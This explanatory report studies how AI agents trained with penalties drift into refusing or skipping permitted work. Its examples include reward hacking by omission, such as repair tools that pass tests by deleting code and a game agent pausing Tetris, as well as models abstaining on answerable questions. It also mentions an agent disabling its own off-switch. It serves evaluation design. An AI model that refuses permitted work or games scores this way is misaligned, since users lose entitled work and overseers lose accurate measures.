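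The refund desk shows why training needs to reward permitted work. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a permitted refund, loses λ points for a forbidden one, and gets 0 for declining. If it can't tell the requests apart and a share q of them is forbidden, paying everyone earns an average of (1 − q) − λq per request. With λ = 1, this beats paying nobody as long as fewer than half the requests are forbidden. An agent that checks the delivery date does better, earning 1 − q. But if permitted refunds earn nothing, paying everyone earns −λq, and the agent can't do better than never paying.

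Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, observed this when training a model to prove theorems. When the only signal was a penalty for failed proof steps, success fell to almost zero in all three training runs, because the model could avoid errors by not attempting anything. They call this the "inaction trap".

In an experiment on command-line tasks, training kept the reward for success and added a penalty for harmful actions and credit for compliant ones. Compared with training on success alone, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode and productive actions rose from about 4 to 13. Few attempts succeeded with either method, so the experiment shows that the agent stayed active but not that it finished more work.

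The choice of rules matters too. On airline tasks, Li and Shi found that general rules such as "confirm before calling" soon led the agent to stop making risky calls. Task-specific rules, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, didn't have this effect, but they didn't produce better average results than rewarding success alone.

Shen's tasks also include permitted examples. Even under the low limit, the agent may send some external requests, so the same tool is permitted up to the limit and forbidden beyond it. Shen also confirms that every task can be completed within the rules by running a solution that does so. In Yu's data, some tools appeared almost entirely in forbidden calls, and the gate refused some of the calls that tasks required. Shen's checks count requests from the environment's records, so they are much less likely to mistake permitted work for a violation.

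Yu's pairs come from trajectories collected before preference training, so if the model starts to avoid the calendar, no new example corrects it. Shen's model, by contrast, keeps attempting tasks during training, and its reward drops if it starts doing less.

Finally, the rule is easier to apply, because counting requests against a stated limit is simpler than deciding whether a calendar event came from the user or an attacker. Neither study changes these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The missing reward for permitted work and the shortage of permitted examples have the most support, because Li and Shi's experiments and Yu's payment data each provide evidence for one of them. Applying Shen's reward to the AgentDojo travel tasks, with a corrected gate, would test this directly.

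### Steering models toward refusal

Developers can also make a model more likely to refuse without training it. *Behavior Beyond Text* tested this by changing the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The experiment used the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests as a "refusal direction". Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model runs, and a larger multiple steers more strongly.

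The table gives results for each model at the strongest setting tested that still produced mostly coherent text. The last column shows what share of tool calls on harmful requests broke a rule. All figures are percentages, before and after steering.

| Model | Harmless requests with a tool call | Harmful requests with an unsafe call | Unsafe share of calls on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 51 → 5 | 27 → 1 | 70 → 25 |
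| Gemma 3 27B | 39 → 7 | 12 → 4 | 77 → 78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 → 12 | 52 → 2 | 67 → 80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66 → 48 | 54 → 24 | 88 → 76 |
| Command R 7B | 42 → 40 | 12 → 4 | 96 → 88 |

In Mistral, Gemma and Llama, steering removed 82–90% of tool calls on harmless requests. Unsafe calls also became rare, but in Gemma and Llama the calls that remained on harmful requests were no safer than before. Steering mainly made these two models act less often, without improving their choice of actions. Mistral's remaining calls look safer, but it made calls on only 2% of harmful requests, too few to support a firm conclusion.

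Steering changes a model while it runs, so these results can't show that training removes permitted actions through the same internal mechanism. Weaker steering sometimes worked better. At a lower setting, Mistral's unsafe calls fell from 27% to 17% of harmful requests, while its tool use on harmless requests stayed about the same (51% before, 52% after). No setting removed nearly all unsafe calls without a large loss of harmless tool use or coherent text, so a developer who increased the strength until violations reached zero would have gone past the settings that preserved permitted work.

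## Reward hacking by leaving things out

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Yu's trained agent, which stopped creating calendar events, is one example, but the problem occurs in many systems that learn or search for a high score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, compares reward hacking to obeying the letter of a law but not its spirit.

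In the familiar kind of reward hacking, the system does something extra. In one anecdote, programs were scored on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores.

A system can also raise its score by leaving out behavior in which errors could be counted. In another experiment from the collection, the scoring rule limited how much processor time a program could use. Some of the evolved programs slept forever, which used no processor time and accomplished nothing. Omission is harder to spot than deleting the files because a sleeping program contains no forbidden step for an investigator to find.

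### When a penalty makes inaction pay

The refund scoring used earlier (1 point for a permitted refund, −λ for a forbidden one, 0 for declining) also shows how large the penalty must be before declining every request scores better than attempting every refund. If each request is permitted with probability p, attempting every refund scores an average of p − λ(1 − p) per request, declining every request scores 0, and paying only the permitted refunds scores p.

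An agent that attempts nothing outscores one that attempts everything when λ, the penalty per violation, exceeds p/(1 − p), where p is the share of requests that are permitted. An agent that attempts only the permitted requests outscores both whenever λ is positive and the requests include both permitted and forbidden ones. It leads the inactive agent by p, regardless of the size of the penalty.

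| Share of requests permitted (p) | Inaction beats attempting everything if λ exceeds | Attempting everything, λ = 5 | Never attempting | Telling cases apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |

The threshold is lower if declining a forbidden request also counts as a success, as it does at the refund desk. Inaction then scores 1 − p, which is the higher score when λ > (2p − 1)/(1 − p). With 80% of requests permitted, the threshold falls from 4 to 3.

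Most agents are in between and can judge each case with some uncertainty. Such an agent should attempt a write only if the probability that the write is permitted exceeds λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 5 this threshold is 83%, so an agent that is 80% sure should decline. That may be reasonable if a forbidden refund really is five times as bad as a missed one. But an agent that looks up the delivery date no longer has to guess, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect which refunds it should pay.

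### Models that stop answering questions they can answer

The calculation gives the best policy, but training doesn't always reach it. The clearest evidence comes from models that answer factual questions, where a wrong answer corresponds to a violation and "I don't know" corresponds to declining.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If answering everything loses points on average, training makes the model answer less often, even on questions it would get right, because the same parameters influence its willingness to answer every question. In this analysis, a model with a separate setting for each question doesn't collapse.

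Che and colleagues prove that a model can slide toward not answering even when developers add the usual term that pulls it back toward its original behavior. If the model answers with probability a, both the learning signal from the reward and the pull toward the original model contain the factor a(1 − a), so both approach zero as a does. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number toward zero, so the training curve seems to show improvement. Within ten training steps in their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could demonstrably still solve.

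Reducing the penalty λ may not help once answers are rare. GRPO, a common training method, compares a group of attempts at the same question and rescales their scores. When answers are rare, each group contains at most one, and that answer's rescaled score depends only on whether it was right or wrong. Che and colleagues show that every penalty then has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much correct work such training can remove. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions people had typed into a search engine. The last column of the table gives each model's score, with 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

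| Training | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −0.17 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 0.13 |
| +1 correct, 0 abstain, −1 wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 0.23 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 0.26 |

The fixed penalty cut wrong answers to 11.5%, but the model also gave fewer correct answers than before training. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the same reward produced 83.0% abstentions and cut correct answers from 23.0% to 11.9%. KARL gave more correct answers and scored higher even by the fixed rule, so a better score did not require this loss.

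Gao and colleagues trace the problem to questions on which the model's attempts include wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer. Such questions are common early in training, and abstaining always looks better than answering on them. KARL therefore penalizes abstaining on a question if any of the model's attempts was correct, and rewards it only if none was. It also begins by training on part of the data with a reward only for correct answers, so abstaining gains nothing there. A developer could adapt this to permissions by penalizing an agent for declining a task that it completed within its permissions on another attempt.

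### Program repair by deletion

The best-documented cases of omission come from automatic program repair. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails, and edits the code until all the tests pass. One such tool, GenProg, makes many altered copies of a program and keeps altering the ones that pass the most tests.

In the talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, described a laboratory's attempt to repair a faulty sorting program with GenProg. The tests checked that the output was in sorted order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another case, attackers could take over a web server through POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. None of the five tests needed these requests to work, and GenProg removed support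 for them. With a sixth test added, GenProg produced a good repair.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that such repairs were typical. They examined patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. Many patches had passed only because the test scripts were faulty. For one image library, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error and ignored its output. Qi and colleagues set those patches aside and studied the "plausible" ones, which gave the right output on every test.

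Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion, meaning they removed a piece of code or made the program leave a function early. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 patches and 22 of AE's 27.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, inserts an early return, or forces a condition to be always true or always false.

| Tool | Faults attempted | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
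|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Kali, which could only delete code, did at least as well as tools that could also add and rearrange it, so passing the tests was no evidence that a tool could do more than delete code. GenProg's original results reported repairs for 55 of the 105 faults.

Some patches deleted a faulty overflow check from the image library, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code. Others left programs unable to handle ordinary input, such as a compression tool that could no longer decompress normal files. Qi and colleagues explain that often the only test that used the affected feature was the one that exposed the fault, so no test required the feature to work. Similarly, if an agent's training data contains a tool only in forbidden calls, no training example requires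 the agent to be able to use that tool.

### Baselines and held-out tests

Kali is a useful baseline because it measures how much of a score a system can earn by deletion alone. Weimer proposed an even simpler check, which is to ask of each test, "Can the empty program pass it?" Agent testers can ask the same about an agent that does nothing. At the refund desk, agent B is a baseline for writes. It scores 80% without making any, so a score of 80% is no evidence that another agent can issue a refund.

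A baseline can show that a test is weak, but finding out what a particular system has lost requires new tests of the function itself. For each plausible but incorrect patch they analyzed, Qi and colleagues wrote a test that exposed the fault. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that Kali's deletions fail immediately on new tests that use the deleted function.

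Better tests don't necessarily lead to better repairs. When Qi and colleagues added their new tests and reran GenProg on the faults it had patched wrongly, it produced 13 more patches, all incorrect. They wrote two more tests to catch these, and GenProg then found no patches. Its possible edits may not have included a correct one. Similarly, an agent that can't fill in the refund form won't learn to do so just because the evaluation counts missing refunds, but the shop will know about them.

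Deletion is sometimes the right repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) gives an example from the programming language PHP, where Kali's patch had the same effect as the developers' fix, which removed the faulty condition entirely.

A deletion can also remove something that hardly anyone uses. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look back on their repair tool, GenProg. In one experiment, a patch closed a security hole in PHP's text-replacement function but disabled replacements of single characters. They replayed 12,000 recorded PHP requests, and the share that got a different reply was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They argue that losing a function may be acceptable when the security hole is severe and nobody is available to fix it properly.

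This is a fair objection to treating every deletion as a failure, and it is why the definition of behavioral collapse covers only actions that are both permitted and needed. But ordinary traffic does not reliably show which functions people need rarely and urgently. If a shop replayed messages from a week when nobody asked for a refund, it might find no difference between agents A and D.

### Pausing Tetris

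A program that learned to play Nintendo games is an example of omission by a system that chooses actions over time. It used a recording of a person playing to find numbers in the game's memory that tended to rise, then searched for button presses that raised them further.

The program played Super Mario Bros. well but did badly in Tetris, where the player must pack falling blocks into complete rows. Placing a block earns a few points, so the program dropped blocks quickly and carelessly and never completed a row. It paused the game just before the next block would have ended it, and never resumed. A count of lost games would have stayed at zero, although anyone watching could see the failure and a count of completed rows would have revealed it.

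Pausing sometimes helped the same program play. In Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames when its character was in danger, until its search came across a promising sequence of moves. It then resumed and killed three monsters. To tell useful waiting from abandoning the task, a tester has to check whether the system resumes its task.

The programmer had already seen a more general version of the problem during development. Some numbers in memory, such as the position in the background music, rise even when the player does nothing. "Press no buttons" sometimes scored so well that all the plans under consideration consisted of waiting. The programmer limited how much weight any one sequence could gain and always kept some completely random plans. These measures kept other actions available to the search, but the score still rewarded waiting.

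### Penalties for side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents with rewards, encountered the incentive for inaction when they tried to prevent unwanted side effects. For example, they wanted an agent to cross a room without breaking a vase, even if nobody had thought to forbid it. One approach lowers the agent's reward when it changes its surroundings.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare each action with doing nothing. They give the agent a set of randomly chosen extra goals and calculate how much the action changes its ability to achieve them:

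reward = task reward − λ × (total change in that ability ÷ total ability after doing nothing)

An agent that does nothing gets no penalty because it changes nothing. In most of the small grid worlds, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, which also ends the episode. Ending the episode puts all the extra goals out of reach, so the fraction of extra goals lost is 1 and reaching the goal square earns 1 − λ after the penalty. If λ is above 1, finishing scores worse than doing nothing, so the agent never finishes.

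This trap is worse than the one at the refund desk. There, the penalty applies only to violations, so an agent that can tell them from permitted refunds can avoid it and still issue the permitted ones. Here, the task requires the penalized action, so better judgment doesn't help.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of making an omelette to illustrate the difficulty. An agent that must always be able to restore the starting state can't break any eggs, however large the reward for cooking. A penalty is more flexible than a ban because a large enough reward can outweigh it. But if the penalty depends only on whether the agent can get back to the comparison state, the agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

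Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many situations the agent can no longer reach, or can reach less easily, because of what it did. Pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck, is therefore penalized more than pushing it aside. One version doesn't penalize reversible actions, such as taking a vase off a conveyor belt. This removes the penalty from much harmless work, but breaking the eggs is still penalized, and giving the penalty too much weight would still keep the agent from making the omelette.

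Both groups therefore check the agent's work when they choose the weight. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a performance measure hidden from the agent, which covers both completing the task and doing it safely. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes effective. They also report "no side effect, incomplete" as a separate outcome, which distinguishes an idle agent from one that finishes the task without side effects. In one of their environments, "no side effect, incomplete" is the best possible outcome, because the agent can reach the goal only by disabling its own off-switch.

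*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends this approach by adjusting λ while the agent runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. An agent that does nothing would also satisfy such a guarantee, unless unfinished tasks count as undesirable.

### Fewer tool calls without lost work

Counting an agent's actions is an easy way to look for omission, but a falling count doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Such counts are hardest to interpret for the agents in *Diversity Over Frequency* that nearly stopped using their visual tool. The tool enlarges part of an image, and the agents answered questions about how objects are arranged in space. The table shows the share of attempts that used the tool and the accuracy on two sets of questions, the first of which resembled the training questions.

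| Training | Tool use, start → end | Accuracy, first set | Accuracy, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | about 20% | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Reward for correct answers | 20% → 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Same, with the tool banned | 0% → 0% | 58.1% | not reported |
| Bonus for using the tool | 20% → 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Encouragement to vary its attempts | 20% → 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |

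With a reward for correct answers, tool use fell by nine-tenths while accuracy on the first set rose by almost five points. The drop on the second set was about 11 of 1,200 questions and could be chance. The most accurate agent also ended up using the tool in only 3% of its attempts. Its improvement depended on having the tool during training, since the same encouragement with the tool banned gave only 57.8% accuracy.

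This isn't behavioral collapse as defined here, because the agent's job was to answer questions and it answered more of them correctly. It already had the whole image, so enlarging part of it was optional, unlike a refund call.

Average accuracy could still hide a drop on questions that depend on very small details. A tester could check this with visual search tasks, which ask about objects so small that the agent practically has to enlarge the image. If accuracy on those tasks had fallen along with tool use, the agent would have been skipping work the tasks required.

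The bonus for tool use turned an activity count into a target. The agent used the tool in every attempt, but its accuracy barely rose on the first set and fell three points on the second. Rewarding a refund agent for each refund call would be worse, because it would also reward forbidden refunds. If the agent issues fewer refunds after retraining, the shop should rerun requests from customers who are entitled to one and check whether they still get their money.

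## What access-control testing checks besides denials

Software engineers already test for wrong refusals when they check access-control policies, the rules that determine which people and programs may read or change what in a computer system. A program called a policy decision point answers each request with "permit" or "deny". Each request names the person or program requesting access, the object, and the action. The tester sends a set of requests and compares each answer with the expected one.

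*Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies* (Martin, Xie and Yu, 2006) treats any unexpected answer to an access request as a sign of a possible error in the policy. A policy that stops a professor from entering grades is faulty, and so is one that lets a student enter them.

Wrong approvals can go unnoticed for a long time. In one example from *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023), the US bank Capital One discovered a breach four months after the original mistake, and the breach affected more than 100 million people. Granting too little access, on the other hand, frustrates users and wastes administrators' time.

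Policy testers look for wrong denials as well as wrong approvals, though wrong approvals are often more dangerous. *Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and Shen, 2018) lists both unauthorized access and denial of service as possible results of a defective policy.

### Policy, rule and condition coverage

A test can reveal an error in a rule only if one of its requests makes the decision point use that rule. Martin, Xie and Yu therefore defined three measures of how much of a policy a test uses. The measures apply to XACML, a standard language in which a system can have several policies. Each policy contains rules, and a rule may have a condition.

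- Policy coverage is the share of policies that apply to at least one request in the test.
- Rule coverage is the share of rules that apply to at least one request.
- Condition coverage counts outcomes. Each condition can be true or false, so k conditions have 2k outcomes, and coverage is the number of outcomes that occur in the test divided by 2k.

A rule can apply to a request even when the rule's condition is false. At the refund desk, the rule "permit a refund within 30 days of delivery" applies to every refund request, and its condition is the 30-day limit. A request on day 40 makes that condition false but still counts toward rule coverage. A request to cancel an order that has already shipped does the same for the cancellation rule. A test with only forbidden refunds and cancellations therefore has 100% rule coverage but 50% condition coverage, because no request makes either condition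 true.

Martin, Xie and Yu found the opposite imbalance in a published set of tests for XACML software. Across the 234 policies on which they measured coverage, 181 requests ended in "permit", only 6 in "deny", and the other 70 in neither. For 172 of the policies, the tests covered every rule but only half of the condition outcomes, often because the policy had a single rule and the only request made its condition true. These tests check whether software interprets the language correctly, so a balance of permits and denials wasn't particularly necessary.

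In a smaller example, a policy for a conference-reviewing system had 15 rules, and its 11 test requests covered 11 of them. One of the four uncovered rules let the program chair read papers. If someone had changed that rule to a denial by mistake, all 11 requests would still have received the same answers, so the tests would have missed the mistake.

### Mutation testing

Coverage shows that a test used a rule, but not that the test would reveal an error in it. Mutation testing checks directly whether the test would reveal one. The tester makes copies of the policy, called mutants, each with one deliberate error, and sends the same requests to every copy. A test "kills" a mutant if at least one request gets a different answer from the mutant than from the original policy. A surviving mutant usually represents an error that the test would miss.

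Martin and Xie (2007), in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, chose their mutants with a fault model, a description of the mistakes people could make when writing a policy. Some are simple slips, such as typing the name of the wrong document. Others are errors of logic, such as letting any permission override every prohibition. Martin and Xie imitate these mistakes with 11 kinds of change, which include:

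- switching a rule's answer from permit to deny, or from deny to permit
- making a condition always true or always false
- making a rule apply to every request or to none
- changing how the system resolves conflicts between rules

Many of these changes can make a policy stricter. If a change makes the refund condition always false, the shop never pays a refund, and only a test that requests a permitted refund can detect that mutant.

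Martin, Xie and Yu used mutants to check whether tests with equal coverage find equally many errors. They generated random requests for three policies from Fedora, software for managing digital collections. They then selected a few requests from each set that together had the same coverage as the whole set.

| Policy | Requests, full set → selection | Mutants killed, full set → selection |
|---|---|---|
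| Hiding of raw data | 200 → 4 | 76.9% → 69.2% |
| Access to one object | 200 → 3 | 94.4% → 77.8% |
| Default policies | 1,000 → 10 | 80.4% → 56.9% |

On average, the selections were 98.5% smaller and killed 19% fewer mutants. That may be a good trade if a person has to check every answer. But coverage was the same before and after selection, so you can't tell from coverage alone how many errors a test will find.

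Martin and Xie reached a similar conclusion with 11 policies and three ways of choosing requests. The figures below are averages over the policies.

| Requests | Number | Rule coverage | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 88.8% | 47.1% |
| Selection from the random requests with equal coverage | 3.6 | 88.8% | 38.3% |
| Requests aimed at a change in each rule | 5.6 | 98.6% | 59.0% |

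Coverage helped predict how many mutants the requests would kill. For one policy, the random requests covered no rules and killed no mutants, while 15 targeted requests covered all 15 rules and killed 96% of the mutants. Low coverage is therefore a clear warning that tests may miss faults. High coverage is only weak evidence that they will catch them, since the random requests for another policy covered every rule but killed only half of the mutants.

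Some surviving mutants may answer every possible request the same way as the original policy, in which case no test could kill them. A separate tool identified fewer than 1% of the mutants as possibly equivalent to the original, but it couldn't analyze every kind of change.

Xu and colleagues also used mutants to compare coverage measures, and found rule coverage "far from adequate" for revealing most defects. Two stricter measures, decision coverage and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), performed better than existing methods. Decision coverage requires tests in which the condition that decides whether a rule takes effect comes out both true and false. MC/DC, which gave the strongest assurance, also requires tests showing that each part of the condition can change the result on its own.

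Suppose the shop pays a refund only if delivery was within 30 days and the item is unused. Three requests satisfy MC/DC:

| Within 30 days? | Unused? | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Permit |
| No | Yes | Deny |
| Yes | No | Deny |

Comparing the permitted request with each forbidden one isolates the effect of one fact. Both comparisons require the permitted request, so forbidden requests alone can't satisfy MC/DC here.

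A simpler method is to generate, for each rule, a request that matches the rule's own role, action and circumstances. *Model-Based Tests for Access Control Policies*, by Pretschner, Mouelhi and Le Traon, evaluated this method on policies for a library, a hospital, an auction site and a meeting system. In three of the four systems, these requests killed more mutants than the same number of random requests. On average, the method used only 17% as many requests as an exhaustive test.

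They could not explain why so few requests worked so well, and they warn against generalizing from four systems. Their mutants also replaced whole parts of a rule, such as the role or the action, rather than shifting a numerical limit. To find an error like the one in the AWS rule that refuses a refund of exactly $500, a tester needs a request right at the limit.

### Properties that only prevent leaks

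Some engineers check general properties of a policy instead of individual requests. For example, a verification program can determine whether any possible request would violate the property "no student can assign grades". This check is exhaustive for each property, but the engineers may not have listed every property that matters.

In *Assessing Quality of Policy Properties in Verification of Access Control Policies*, Martin, Xie and Hu look for these gaps with mutants, which are copies of the policy with one rule's answer reversed. A mutant is killed if a property that held for the original policy fails for the mutant. The share of mutants killed indicates how much of the policy the properties protect.

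Their small example is a university policy with two rules. Faculty may view and assign grades, and students may receive their final grades. Engineers had specified three properties:

1. No student can assign final grades.
2. All faculty members can assign grades.
3. Nobody can both assign and receive final grades.

Reversing the faculty rule breaks the second property, which kills that mutant. Reversing the student rule breaks none of the three properties, so a university could pass the check even if no student received a grade. Martin, Xie and Hu therefore added a fourth property, that all students can receive their final grades, and the share of mutants killed rose from 50% to 100%.

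The two prohibitions on the list could not have killed either mutant, because both mutants only take access away.

The same gap appeared on a larger scale in Continue, a web-based system for managing conferences. Its nine properties killed 72 of 298 mutants (24%) for one version of the policy and 76 of 306 (25%) for another. A low share is expected with so few properties for about 300 rules, but most of the surviving mutants changed permissions to denials. For example, no property failed when an administrator lost the right to read one piece of information about committee members. The properties were good at finding leaks because many of the policy's lists of permissions end with a general denial, and reversing it exposes sensitive information.

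Martin, Xie and Hu recommend adding properties that guarantee access where it is appropriate. They define control as "not only preventing the leakage of data but also permitting access" to necessary information. Hu works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but the paper is a research proposal, not official NIST guidance.

Killing every mutant doesn't prove that a list of properties is complete, and a property can be worth having even if it kills none. The ban on students assigning grades killed no mutants because the policy has no rule about it to reverse. The ban would still matter if someone later added a rule that let students assign grades.

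### Applying the method to the refund desk

Agent testers can use the same method to judge their own tests, although these studies of access control didn't involve AI agents. The shop's policy has two rules, one permitting refunds within 30 days and one permitting cancellations before shipping. It refuses everything else. Three of the candidate agents behave as if they followed a mutant of this policy:

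- Agent C, which does whatever customers ask, follows a policy whose conditions are always true.
- Agent B, which never writes, follows a policy in which both permissions have become denials.
- Agent D, which never issues a refund, follows a policy in which only the refund permission has become a denial.

The table shows which of these agents the shop would detect as it adds requests to its test.

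| Requests in the test | Condition outcomes covered | Agent C | Agent B | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden refunds and cancellations | 2 of 4 | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| The same, plus permitted cancellations | 3 of 4 | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| The same, plus permitted refunds | 4 of 4 | Detected | Detected | Detected |

Condition coverage rises with each addition, which is a sign that the test with only forbidden requests would miss B and D. Rule coverage doesn't reveal this because it is 100% in every row.

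Permitted refund requests alone would be enough to detect B and D. But they would miss an agent that issued refunds and never canceled an order, so the test needs permitted requests for each tool. The shop also has to score these requests, because a violation count doesn't include them.

The shop can check its test before it has a faulty agent by disabling the refund tool of an agent that works well and running the test again. If the score doesn't change, the test wouldn't reveal an agent that had stopped issuing refunds. Disabling each write tool in turn would show which missing abilities the test can detect.

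Testing a permitted request takes more preparation than testing a forbidden one. Pretschner and colleagues explain that before a test can return a library book, someone has to borrow it. Similarly, the shop's refund test needs an order delivered within the last 30 days and a working refund tool. Without these, even an agent that follows the policy perfectly could fail.

### Do-nothing agents on τ-bench

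Agent benchmarks can have the same gap. τ-bench, from the customer-service software company Sierra, has agents help simulated airline and retail customers. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried an agent that only returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

The do-nothing agent scored well because some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome in those cases is an unchanged database, which an agent can produce without looking up the ticket or knowing the rule. The same agent scored only 6% on the retail tasks.

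The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on the 50 airline tasks. At least seven scored below this 38% baseline, including capable models such as GPT-5, which scored 30%. Such a model must have failed some tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing, so its score combines points lost through wrong actions with points earned by completing work. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, or 27 tasks. Doing nothing passes 19, so at least 8 of its successes required action, but the exact number can't be determined from the total score.

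In March 2026, Sierra released fixes to the benchmark's airline, retail and telecom tasks. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes the fixes as correcting wrong expected actions, removing ambiguities and tightening the scoring. A separate version, Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks and drops those with wrong answer keys, unclear descriptions or impossible dates. Neither description lists agents passing tasks by doing nothing among the problems it addresses.

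The revisions don't seem to have fixed that problem. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) audited the scoring of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, the benchmark's second version. In 24 of the airline tasks, the correct solution makes no change to the database, and in 23 of these the scoring checks only the database, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The audit includes the banking tasks that Sierra introduced along with its fixes, so it probably covers the revised airline tasks too.

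Zhang, Bai and colleagues applied a form of mutation testing to agent runs instead of policies. They took a correct run and removed one step or slightly changed one detail, so that the run should fail. They also made harmless changes, such as adding a lookup, after which the run should still pass.

| Result of the audit | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Rejects inaction and every faulty run | 89 |
| Rejects inaction but accepts at least one faulty run | 33 |
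| Correct solution changes nothing in the database | 24 |

For the 33 tasks in the middle row, the scoring caught only 53% of the faulty runs on average. An agent that did nothing would fail all of these tasks, but one that skipped a single required step could often pass. A do-nothing baseline therefore can't show whether the scoring would detect a smaller loss.

A permission test needs tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because they detect agents like C, which do whatever customers ask. It also needs tasks that require a permitted write, with a separate score for each group.

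### Tests generated from a written requirement

Most operators don't have a set of permitted and forbidden requests to test with. Microsoft's open-source tool ASSERT generates one from a written requirement and scores permissible and impermissible behavior separately. It expands the requirement into categories of behavior that a person can review, then writes realistic conversations for each category. It runs these conversations with the actual agent and records the agent's tool calls as well as its replies, so it can check whether the agent verified a customer's authorization before reading an account.

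Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* demonstrates the tool on a bank's support agent. The requirement was that nobody may read or change a sensitive customer's data without verified authorization. The agent had a reliable gate for deposit accounts, but developers had later added loans, brokerage accounts and client records without connecting them to that gate. The generated tests revealed the gap because they covered all these services.

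Across 72 test prompts, the rate of impermissible behavior was 8% for the original agent, 6% after Microsoft added a defensive instruction, and zero with a gate that covered every service. None of the three versions failed on permissible behavior, so the gate prevented the violations without any measured loss of permitted work.

The results differed when customers used pressure or claimed authority they hadn't proved. Software can't identify such requests from a single field, so Microsoft tried two other defenses on 120 new cases. One was stricter instructions, and the other was a classifier, a model used to detect coercive requests. Both reduced impermissible behavior to zero. But with the stricter instructions, the agent failed on permissible behavior in 47% of cases, compared with 27% for both the original agent and the version with the classifier. Measuring only violations would have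 made the two defenses look equally good.

The classifier did no measured harm, but it left the failure rate at 27%. The agent and its customers were artificial, and Microsoft was demonstrating its own tools, so these rates don't predict what another company would find.

Generated tests also depend on a correct interpretation of the requirement. If the tool omits a kind of permitted request, no test will cover it, and if the tool misclassifies a permitted request as forbidden, the test will penalize the agent for correctly fulfilling it. The shop should compare the generated cases with its policy before relying on the scores.

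### Where the comparison with agents fails

All of these methods apply directly to a gate, which is a policy decision point with written rules. Testing each rule of Yu's calendar gate with a permitted request could have revealed that the gate didn't recognize the word "add". Agents are harder to test than gates for several reasons.

A policy engine is deterministic, so if it permits a refund once, it will permit an identical request every time. An agent may pay a refund once and fail to pay it on an identical request. An agent that pays only 80% of valid refunds would pass a test with one valid request 80% of the time, but it would have only about an 11% chance of paying all the refunds in a test with ten independent requests.

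A tester also can't list every rule an agent follows. The shop can test the two rules in its policy, but the agent may have picked up others in training. For example, it might refuse refunds to customers who mention a lawyer, although the policy says nothing about lawyers. A policy engine can't make this mistake because it reads only the fields named in its rules, such as the delivery date, whereas an agent reads the whole conversation. An agent test therefore has to cover every condition in the policy and also vary details that shouldn't affect the decision.

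A policy engine can only permit or deny a request, while an agent can also defer, so testers have to decide in advance which responses count as completing the task.

Each policy mutant contains one small error, on the assumption that a test that finds small errors will also find complicated ones. Pretschner and colleagues caution that the relation between mutants and real policy faults still needs study. The assumption is even less certain for agents, because training can change many behaviors at once. Disabling the refund tool imitates an agent that never issues refunds, but not one that issues them only for small amounts or only when the customer is polite.

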